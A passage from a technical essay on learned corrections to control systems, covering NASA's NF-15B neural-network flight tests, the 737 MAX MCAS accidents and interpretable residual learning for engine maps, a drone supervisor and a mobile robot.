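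However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test with rapid stick movements. This raised the gain further and reduced the safety margin at high frequencies, where too much gain can make the structure vibrate. The networks respond only to tracking error, so they would not react to a shrinking margin until oscillations began.

The results with a frozen stabilator were mixed. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The table shows their ratings for holding a precise position, taken from Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*.

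| Position of the frozen stabilator | Pilot A, networks off | Pilot A, networks on | Pilot B, networks off | Pilot B, networks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 sideways |
| 2 degrees off | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 sideways |
| 4 degrees off | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 sideways |

Pilot A said the aircraft with the stabilator 2 degrees off felt much like an undamaged one when the networks were on. In the same condition, Pilot B experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which a pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and keep it swinging. The floating limiter, which acts on commands that keep pushing in one direction, did not prevent this. An oscillation keeps reversing, so it can stay inside the limiter's window.

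The pilots were also adapting. Pilot A rated the first row's failure 5 on his first attempt without the networks and 3 on a later flight. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes noticed that pilots had unconsciously begun moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. This made pitch and roll movements occur together, which may have affected what the networks learned. With so few ratings, the networks' contribution is hard to separate from the pilots'.

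### Tracing the oscillation to one weight

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes then looked for the cause of the roll oscillation. They took the weights recorded at the end of each formation flight, held them constant in a linear model of the aircraft and calculated how it would respond to the stick. The two flights that Pilot B had rated 7 showed unusual responses. They examined one of these flights in detail and found that most of the unusual response came from a single weight, which fed roll motion into the pitch command.

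Setting this weight to zero in the model made the roll response normal again, but the weight had also been reducing unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled, and that benefit was lost. The engineers found that changing one weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.5 also restored the response, with no apparent drawback.

The software had not made this change because it ignored errors below a threshold, which engineers had set at 120 percent of the errors they saw when flying a healthy aircraft in the simulator. During the oscillation, the roll errors stayed below the threshold, so they did not change that weight. The learned component's failure can therefore be traced to a design decision that anyone can understand.

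This is good evidence that engineers can diagnose a learned correction, but the conditions were favourable. The network was a weighted sum with a few named inputs, and the computer stored its signals whenever it was on. An engineer who sets one weight in a large neural network to zero will seldom learn anything so specific. Bosworth also found one weight that changed roughly in proportion to the severity of the canard failure. A maintenance crew might have been able to judge the damage from a record of that weight, although the other weights gave no clear indication.

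### A larger correction that handled better

Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, found a deeper problem in the first design. The learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. One of the inputs was the output of the PID term, which is itself calculated from the error. In simplified form, if the error is *e* and the input is *ce*, the size of the change is proportional to

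$$e \times c\,e = c\,e^2$$

The square of the error is positive whether the aircraft is rotating too fast or too slowly, so the weight tends to grow in one direction, which has the same effect as raising the gain. The correction also reached the flight computers about 50 to 60 milliseconds late, and a high gain combined with a delay causes oscillation. The oscillation produced more error, which made the weight grow faster.

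The redesigned networks no longer used the PID term's output as an input. The team also lowered and simplified the thresholds, slowed learning during aggressive manoeuvres and made unused weights shrink over time. The table compares the designs when the left stabilator is frozen in its normal position.

| | Average pilot rating | Largest error in roll rate |
|---|---|---|
| No networks | 4 | about 14 degrees per second |
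| First networks | 5 | about the same or worse |
| Redesigned networks | 3 | 7 degrees per second |

The redesigned roll network added a much larger correction than the first one. If NASA had responded to the oscillation by tightening the limit on the correction, it would probably have reduced the harm but might also have ruled out the design that worked.

Bomben and colleagues found that the base controller also contributed significantly to the unwanted mixing of pitch and roll, because its aerodynamic model assumed an undamaged aircraft. The team had to replace the base controller's yaw control with a simpler conventional design before the networks could reduce the problem. An earlier version of the base had a higher gain and compensated for most failures by itself, leaving the networks little to do, which is broadly consistent with the disturbance argument for motor drives. But that version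 risked making the structure vibrate. When the engineers lowered the gain, the networks had to contribute significantly more.

Falling back to the conventional laws was gentler in these tests than it might be after real damage. The failures existed only in software, and Bomben and colleagues describe disengagement as a return to the "baseline aircraft", so switching the networks off apparently removed the failure too. If a stabilator really jammed, the pilot would have to fly the damaged aircraft on the conventional laws alone. Even in the tests, the team avoided larger stabilator failures because the sudden change on disengagement would have been too violent.

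### MCAS and two accidents

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, calls the circumstances of the two crashes strikingly similar.

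The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that sets the aircraft's balance in pitch. MCAS acted on top of the pilots' commands, whereas a residual acts on top of a controller's. The pilots had to counteract MCAS when it was wrong.

On the Lion Air flight, MCAS acted on a bad measurement. It received data from only one angle-of-attack sensor, which was faulty, according to a published summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. The code could therefore work as designed and still push a normally flying aircraft towards the sea. Testing the code alone, with correct readings, would not have revealed the problem.

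Like the F-15's networks, which ran on a single computer, MCAS had a single point of failure. NASA's engineers assumed that the computer would fail and put a limiter in the redundant flight computers to contain the effects. That limiter might not have caught a bad sensor, because a false reading can produce a command that changes slowly enough to look normal. Comparing two sensors addresses this problem more directly. The 737 MAX was supposed to have an alert for disagreement between angle-of-attack readings, but the alert did not work, and the House Committee's report devotes a chapter to how that happened.

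### A limit per action and the accumulated effect

MCAS could also activate repeatedly, which the House Committee's report treats as a separate problem. The limit on a single activation is little help in judging the danger unless one also knows how often the system can activate and how much the pilots can undo between activations.

In a made-up example, an automatic system moves the stabiliser 1 degree nose-down each time it activates. The pilots move it back by 0.7 degrees before the next activation, so 0.3 degrees remain each time. Just after activation number *n*, the stabiliser is out of position by

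$$1 + 0.3\,(n-1)$$

degrees. Suppose that the pilots can hold the nose up by pulling on the control column as long as the stabiliser is no more than 2 degrees out. After the fourth activation it is 1.9 degrees out, and after the fifth it is 2.2. The system has kept to its limit of 1 degree every time, but the pilots can no longer hold the nose up.

Limiting the speed of each movement would give the pilots more time to undo it, but the error would still build up if they undid only part of it. In this example, limiting the total movement to 1.5 degrees would keep the aircraft controllable. The software would have to measure that total from a fixed position, because if it restarted the count whenever the pilots intervened, the limit would again apply only to each action.

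Some learned controllers can also accumulate corrections. Most residual controllers for motors and grids calculate the correction afresh at each step, so it can't build up, although its effects on the plant may. Corrections can build up in the command where each action starts from the result of the last one, as with the hotel valves. The building policy that changed a setpoint in increments had a comfort range to limit the total change.

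A tight limit on the total correction would have blocked the large, lasting correction that an F-15 with a frozen stabilator needed. NASA's floating limiter therefore restricted how fast a command could grow, how long it could stay at the edge of its allowed range, and how large it could become in total. With the first two restrictions in place, the engineers could leave the third fairly loose.

### Readable to engineers, opaque to the crew

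Engineers could read MCAS's code, and investigators could explain its part in the Lion Air accident, but the crew had much less information. KNKT's findings describe MCAS as undisclosed. The House Committee's report states that pilots were not informed about MCAS, that references to it were removed, and that Boeing rejected the idea of an indicator light for it. *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (Karmini and Mason, 2019) states that the pilots were never told how to respond quickly if the system malfunctioned.

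The crew's main flight display showed warnings about speed and altitude, according to a figure from the accident report reproduced in a case study by Code7700, a site for pilots. Those warnings suggest a problem with the instruments but give no sign that an automatic system is moving the tail.

The fault could have been found after the aircraft's previous flight. That crew had similar problems, but their entry in the defect record was incomplete and nobody corrected the fault. Engineers investigating a residual controller also rely on operators' reports, and a crew is unlikely to name a system it hasn't heard of.

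If the nose keeps dropping, a general procedure for unwanted movement of the stabiliser can work without the pilot knowing which system is responsible, provided the symptom is easy to recognise and the crew has time. The House Committee's staff concluded, however, that the design rested on faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond.

NASA's pilots, by contrast, knew when the networks were on, because switching them on with a simulated failure could take 14 separate actions, each checked with the control room. The pilots also had three ways to disconnect the networks. Engineers on the ground watched the weights on a screen, and a display showed in red which limit the aircraft had exceeded. The pilots couldn't have explained a network's command from the cockpit, and the networks were harder to interpret than MCAS would have been, but NASA's operators were still better placed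 to deal with them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Boeing, since an airline can't have a team of engineers monitor every flight. But no such team is needed to tell crews that a system exists, show them when it is active and give them a practised way to switch it off.

### How far the later changes went

Limits on speed and total effect, together with disclosure, would in principle solve both problems. After the Indonesian findings came out in October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that software changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever happening again, according to The Phnom Penh Post. This assurance comes from the manufacturer and concerns the conditions of one accident. To check it, an engineer would need to know whether the new limit covers all activations together, whether the software compares sensors before acting, and whether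 the pilots can always overcome the largest movement it can make.

Disclosure took longer. Good Morning America reported in September 2020, a year and a half after the second crash, that aviation authorities and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union were meeting in London to review Boeing's proposed training. Training can help pilots understand MCAS, but it doesn't help with other automatic systems that a manufacturer leaves out of the manual.

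Boeing and the US aviation regulator both suggested that the original aircraft's certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee's staff took this as evidence that the regulatory system itself was flawed. If the aircraft did comply, the rules allowed a system that could repeatedly push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor, without the crew knowing the system existed.

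## Engine maps and a drone supervisor: corrections that engineers can read

Engineers could read MCAS because it was ordinary code. Some designers try to make learned corrections readable too by restricting their form as well as their size. The learned part then contributes a number in a table or one of a few named commands.

### From a network to a table

An engine's control unit looks up many of its settings in tables called maps. Laflamme and colleagues explain in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (2025) that maps are inefficient to optimise, but carmakers keep using them because they are simple and transparent, need little computing power and fit regulatory processes.

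*Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* uses a residual to revise one such map for a diesel engine. The map sets a target for the air entering the engine on each stroke, based on engine speed and the amount of fuel injected. Too little air causes soot and can reduce power, while too much raises combustion temperatures and produces more nitrogen oxides (NOx). A conventional controller moves the valves and turbocharger to reach the target, so during training the correction is a setpoint residual.

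The network runs on a small separate computer connected to the control unit and adds a limited correction to the target. After training, the team calculates the network's correction at the speed and fuel quantity of each cell in the map and adds it to that cell permanently. The revised map then becomes the base for another round with a new network.

The vehicle therefore ends up running a table. The paper calls its training process explainable, but the word fits the finished table better because it contains no network. The conversion is simple because the network receives the same two inputs as the map. A network that also used recent history couldn't be stored in these cells. For a PID base, the paper proposes retuning the constants to imitate the network as closely as possible.

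The limit applies to each round and not to the total, as with the stacked corrections for voltage control. After four rounds, the air target in part of the map had fallen to 60 percent of its starting value. Engineers can at least inspect the map between rounds.

### 411 hours on a test bench

The team connected a real control unit to a simulated car with a two-litre diesel engine. The car drove the same 430.9-second stretch of a standard driving cycle 2,463 times, at an average of 37.6 kilometres per hour. The driving took 295 hours and training the networks took another 116, about 17 days in total.

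According to the paper, the method needs "significantly less time" than conventional calibration and almost no human intervention. The paper doesn't report how long conventional calibration takes, so the time saved is unknown. Engineers still have to choose how heavily the reward penalises NOx, soot and errors in boost pressure.

The team started from a suboptimal map, which produced between 3.5 and 4 grams of NOx per run. The best network reduced this to 1.05 grams. A fairer comparison is with the manufacturer's map, which scored −574.9 on the reward against −570.6 for the best network, a difference of less than 1 percent. The network's score was measured with the network itself running, before it was converted into a map. The team expects the conversion to cause a slight loss but doesn't measure it. They describe the final map as comparable to the manufacturer's, with less NOx and slightly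 more soot.

### Comparing the maps cell by cell

An engineer can compare the old and new maps side by side. In this made-up extract, each cell gives the air target, in milligrams per stroke, before and after training.

| Fuel per stroke | 1,500 rpm | 3,500 rpm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 400 → 240 | 600 → 600 |
| 40 mg | 700 → 700 | 900 → 900 |

Training changed only the cell for low speed and light load, where it cut the fresh-air target by 40 percent. This makes sense to an engine specialist, because less fresh air leaves room for more recirculated exhaust gas, which lowers the combustion temperature and reduces NOx. If the engine later runs badly at light load, the engineer can restore the old value in that cell and repeat the test.

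Control units normally interpolate between cells, so the change also affects targets between them. At 2,500 rpm and 5 milligrams of fuel, the target drops from 500 to 420, even if the car never ran there during training. The target also rises more steeply with engine speed, from 240 to 600 instead of from 400 to 600.

The training drive consisted mostly of light and medium loads, and the networks barely changed the parts of the map that the drive rarely reached. An unchanged cell, such as the 900 in the corner, may therefore hold a good value, or the training may have provided no evidence about it.

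The comparison also doesn't show how emissions change over time. The learned strategy produced higher momentary NOx peaks than the manufacturer's, although its total NOx was lower. An engineer has to run the driving cycle to see these peaks, because they depend on how the engine moves between cells. Errors in the simulated engine are just as hard to spot. If the simulation underestimates soot at light load, training will set the air too low in those cells, and the resulting values may still look plausible.

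A fixed map also makes failures easier to investigate. It always gives the same target for the same speed and fuel, so it can't gradually learn to cancel the effect of a failing sensor. The conventional controller that tracks the target can still mask some faults.

### Seven named commands

Iscan and Temiz (2026), in *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering*, keep the learned part running but give it only seven options. It is a supervisor that sits above the autopilot of a simulated fixed-wing drone. At each step it either leaves the mission's command alone or changes the airspeed by 2 metres per second, the altitude by 10 metres, or the heading by 3 degrees, in either direction.

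The software applies each change to the mission's original command, so the changes don't build up, though their effects on the flight path can. At 112 metres per second, the highest speed any mission calls for, a drone flying 3 degrees off its heading for 55 seconds would end up about 320 metres off course.

The supervisor intervenes only when a measure of difficulty is high enough, for example when the altitude error reaches 35 metres or the wind 8 metres per second. It then scores the available changes. Without some smaller terms, the score of a change *a* in situation *s* is

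$$S(a) = Q(s,a) - 0.85\,A(a)$$

*Q* comes from a learned table that estimates the future reward of each change in each type of situation. *A* comes from a hand-written predictor that compares the change with doing nothing, and a negative value means the change looks better. Suppose doing nothing has a *Q* of −3.0, and climbing has a *Q* of −3.2 and an *A* of −0.5. Climbing scores about −2.8 and is chosen. Doing nothing had the higher *Q*, so an engineer can tell that the choice to climb came from the predictor.

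A risk filter removes some options before the choice is made, but doing nothing is always available. In strong wind, the filter forbids heading changes if the drone is more than 10 metres off its path, and climbing if the airspeed error exceeds 10 metres per second. It also rejects changes that, according to the predictor, would make the situation much worse. When the load on the aircraft or the strain on its actuators is high, the filter's risk test allows only speeding up, descending or doing nothing, and at the highest level it allows only doing nothing.

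The filter has two large gaps. It still allows a change that fails these tests if the predictor rates the change at least as good as doing nothing, unless the ban on heading changes applies. And when the wind is strong and the drone is more than 25 metres off its path, the software skips both the predictor and the filter and relies on the learned table, which has its own shorter list of options for high loads. Iscan and Temiz chose this because the predictor is least reliable in such conditions, but it means the filter is off in some of the situations where it might matter most.

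### Does the log explain the choice?

Anyone can understand a drone supervisor's action such as "descend 10 metres", but a correction of 1.8 newton-metres to an ankle joint means little without the rest of the log.

The reason for the action is only partly readable. The software records the scores and whether the filter removed anything, so an engineer can largely reconstruct why climbing beat doing nothing. The predictor consists of rules that engineers wrote. The learned value of −3.2 is harder to explain. After each step, the software updates the table by

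$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.12\,\bigl(\rho + 0.95\,Q_{\text{next}} - Q\bigr)$$

where *ρ* is the reward just received and *Q*<sub>next</sub> the best value in the new situation. Each entry therefore condenses a history of earlier flights, and an engineer who wants to know why it is −3.2 needs that history.

The table also kept changing during the tests, since there was no separate training phase. An investigator would need a copy from the moment of the failure. While learning is on, the table-only version of the supervisor also picks some actions at random, at a rate that starts at 5 percent. The log marks these choices, but the only explanation for them is a random number.

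The seven names don't cover everything that was added to the autopilot. A separate energy helper, which uses fixed formulas and no learning, can adjust the throttle, pitch and elevator whenever a change is active or the wind is strong. The full supervisor had a change active in 89 percent of samples, so the helper could act in at least that many. If an engineer reran a flight with the supervisor held at "no change", the helper could switch off too, and the engineer wouldn't know which of the two had made the difference.

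### What the supervisor achieved

Iscan and Temiz simulated 20 scenarios lasting 45 to 60 seconds, once with each controller. The table-only version uses the same seven options and helper, but not the predictor or risk filter.

| | Autopilot alone | Table-only supervisor | Full supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean path error | 338.6 m | 88.8 m | 44.8 m |
| Median path error | 170.7 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |
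| Mean altitude error | 114.1 m | 65.8 m | 64.7 m |
| Mean airspeed error | 10.5 m/s | 15.1 m/s | 15.2 m/s |

The autopilot on its own had the smallest airspeed error in all 20 scenarios. Corrections to path and altitude use thrust and pitch that would otherwise hold the speed. The altitude and airspeed errors are also hard to compare, because they are measured against the command after the supervisor has changed it. The silent alarm in the office example had the same weakness.

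About 95 percent of the difference in mean path error between the two supervisors comes from two scenarios with strong gusts or turbulence. In those scenarios, the full supervisor's path errors were 57 and 215 metres, well above the 25 metres at which it can switch to using the learned table. It may have flown much of that time without its predictor and filter, so it's hard to be sure that they caused the difference.

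In a separate set of 1,000 eight-second flights per controller, the autopilot alone stayed closest to the path, with an average error of 0.87 metres, compared with 1.17 metres for the full supervisor. It also did slightly better in a single one-minute combat manoeuvre. The aircraft is an unusual 1.56-kilogram drone with a nominal speed of 140 metres per second, which Iscan and Temiz describe as a stress-test setting.

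### Plots of when corrections occur

Some researchers leave the form of the correction open and try to interpret it afterwards. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained corrections for a real robot with arms on a wheeled platform. The base controller is itself a frozen neural network.

In one task, the robot drives to a table and puts a piece of bread on a plate. It succeeded in 10 of 20 trials without the learned corrections and in 19 of 20 with them. Gong and colleagues plotted the corrections to the platform's forward speed and the arm's vertical motion, two of the ten numbers in each command. The corrections were concentrated where the platform accelerated and where the arm lowered the bread. They conclude from this that the learned policy is "physically interpretable".

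The plots fit the base's ten failures, six of which came from a badly positioned platform and four from releasing the bread at the wrong height. Correcting forward speed or arm height is a sensible response to either. But the paper doesn't plot the corrections in any failed run. If the same burst of correction appears whenever the arm goes down, in both successful and failed runs, an engineer who sees it in a log can't use it to tell why the bread missed the plate.

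*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) describes a robot whose learned correction passes through a gate, and compares two ways of training that gate. One gate was trained on states in which corrections were active, and the other on states just before a person intervened. When both were tested on ten runs of the base policy without any corrections, the first gate never opened and the second opened in all ten.

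This is probably because a correction moves the robot into states it wouldn't reach by itself. A record of when corrections occur then comes from a robot that is already receiving help, so it may be a poor guide to when help is needed. The result is also based on only ten runs, and a gate that opens in every run doesn't separate the runs that would have failed from the rest.

The same work also confines the learned correction to the few directions of joint movement that account for most of the human corrections. If people mostly lowered the wrist while turning it, that combined movement would become one direction, and an engineer could read how far the correction went along it. This would describe the correction more compactly than a list of joint angles, but it wouldn't explain why the network produced that amount.

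To test whether a pattern helps diagnosis, engineers could choose a warning rule from some runs and check whether it predicts failures in others. One failure in 20 trials is far too few for this test. In a longer task, Gong and colleagues trace most of the remaining failures to the arm's narrow reach and to sticking wheels, which their limited corrections couldn't overcome. A correction stuck at its limit might be a better warning of such problems than when the correction appears.

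### What a readable form costs

None of these works measures how much performance is lost by making the corrections readable. For the engine, the final map's score is missing. The best network beat the manufacturer's map by only 4.3 points, so a slight loss in conversion could have removed that advantage. For the drone, Iscan and Temiz don't test a supervisor that can choose changes of any size or combine two at once. Correcting the path increased the airspeed error, but there is no evidence that limiting the supervisor to seven options caused the increase.

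Restricting the form of a correction can even improve performance. Gong and colleagues compared a single network that corrected the whole robot with separate networks for the platform and the arms. The average success rate on two tasks was 50 percent with the single network, 80 percent with separate ones, and 85 percent when the arm network also received the platform's correction. They split the correction to make learning easier, but the split also lets an engineer switch off either part separately. To test one part at a time in the 85 percent version, the engineer would have to keep feeding the arm network the recorded platform correction.
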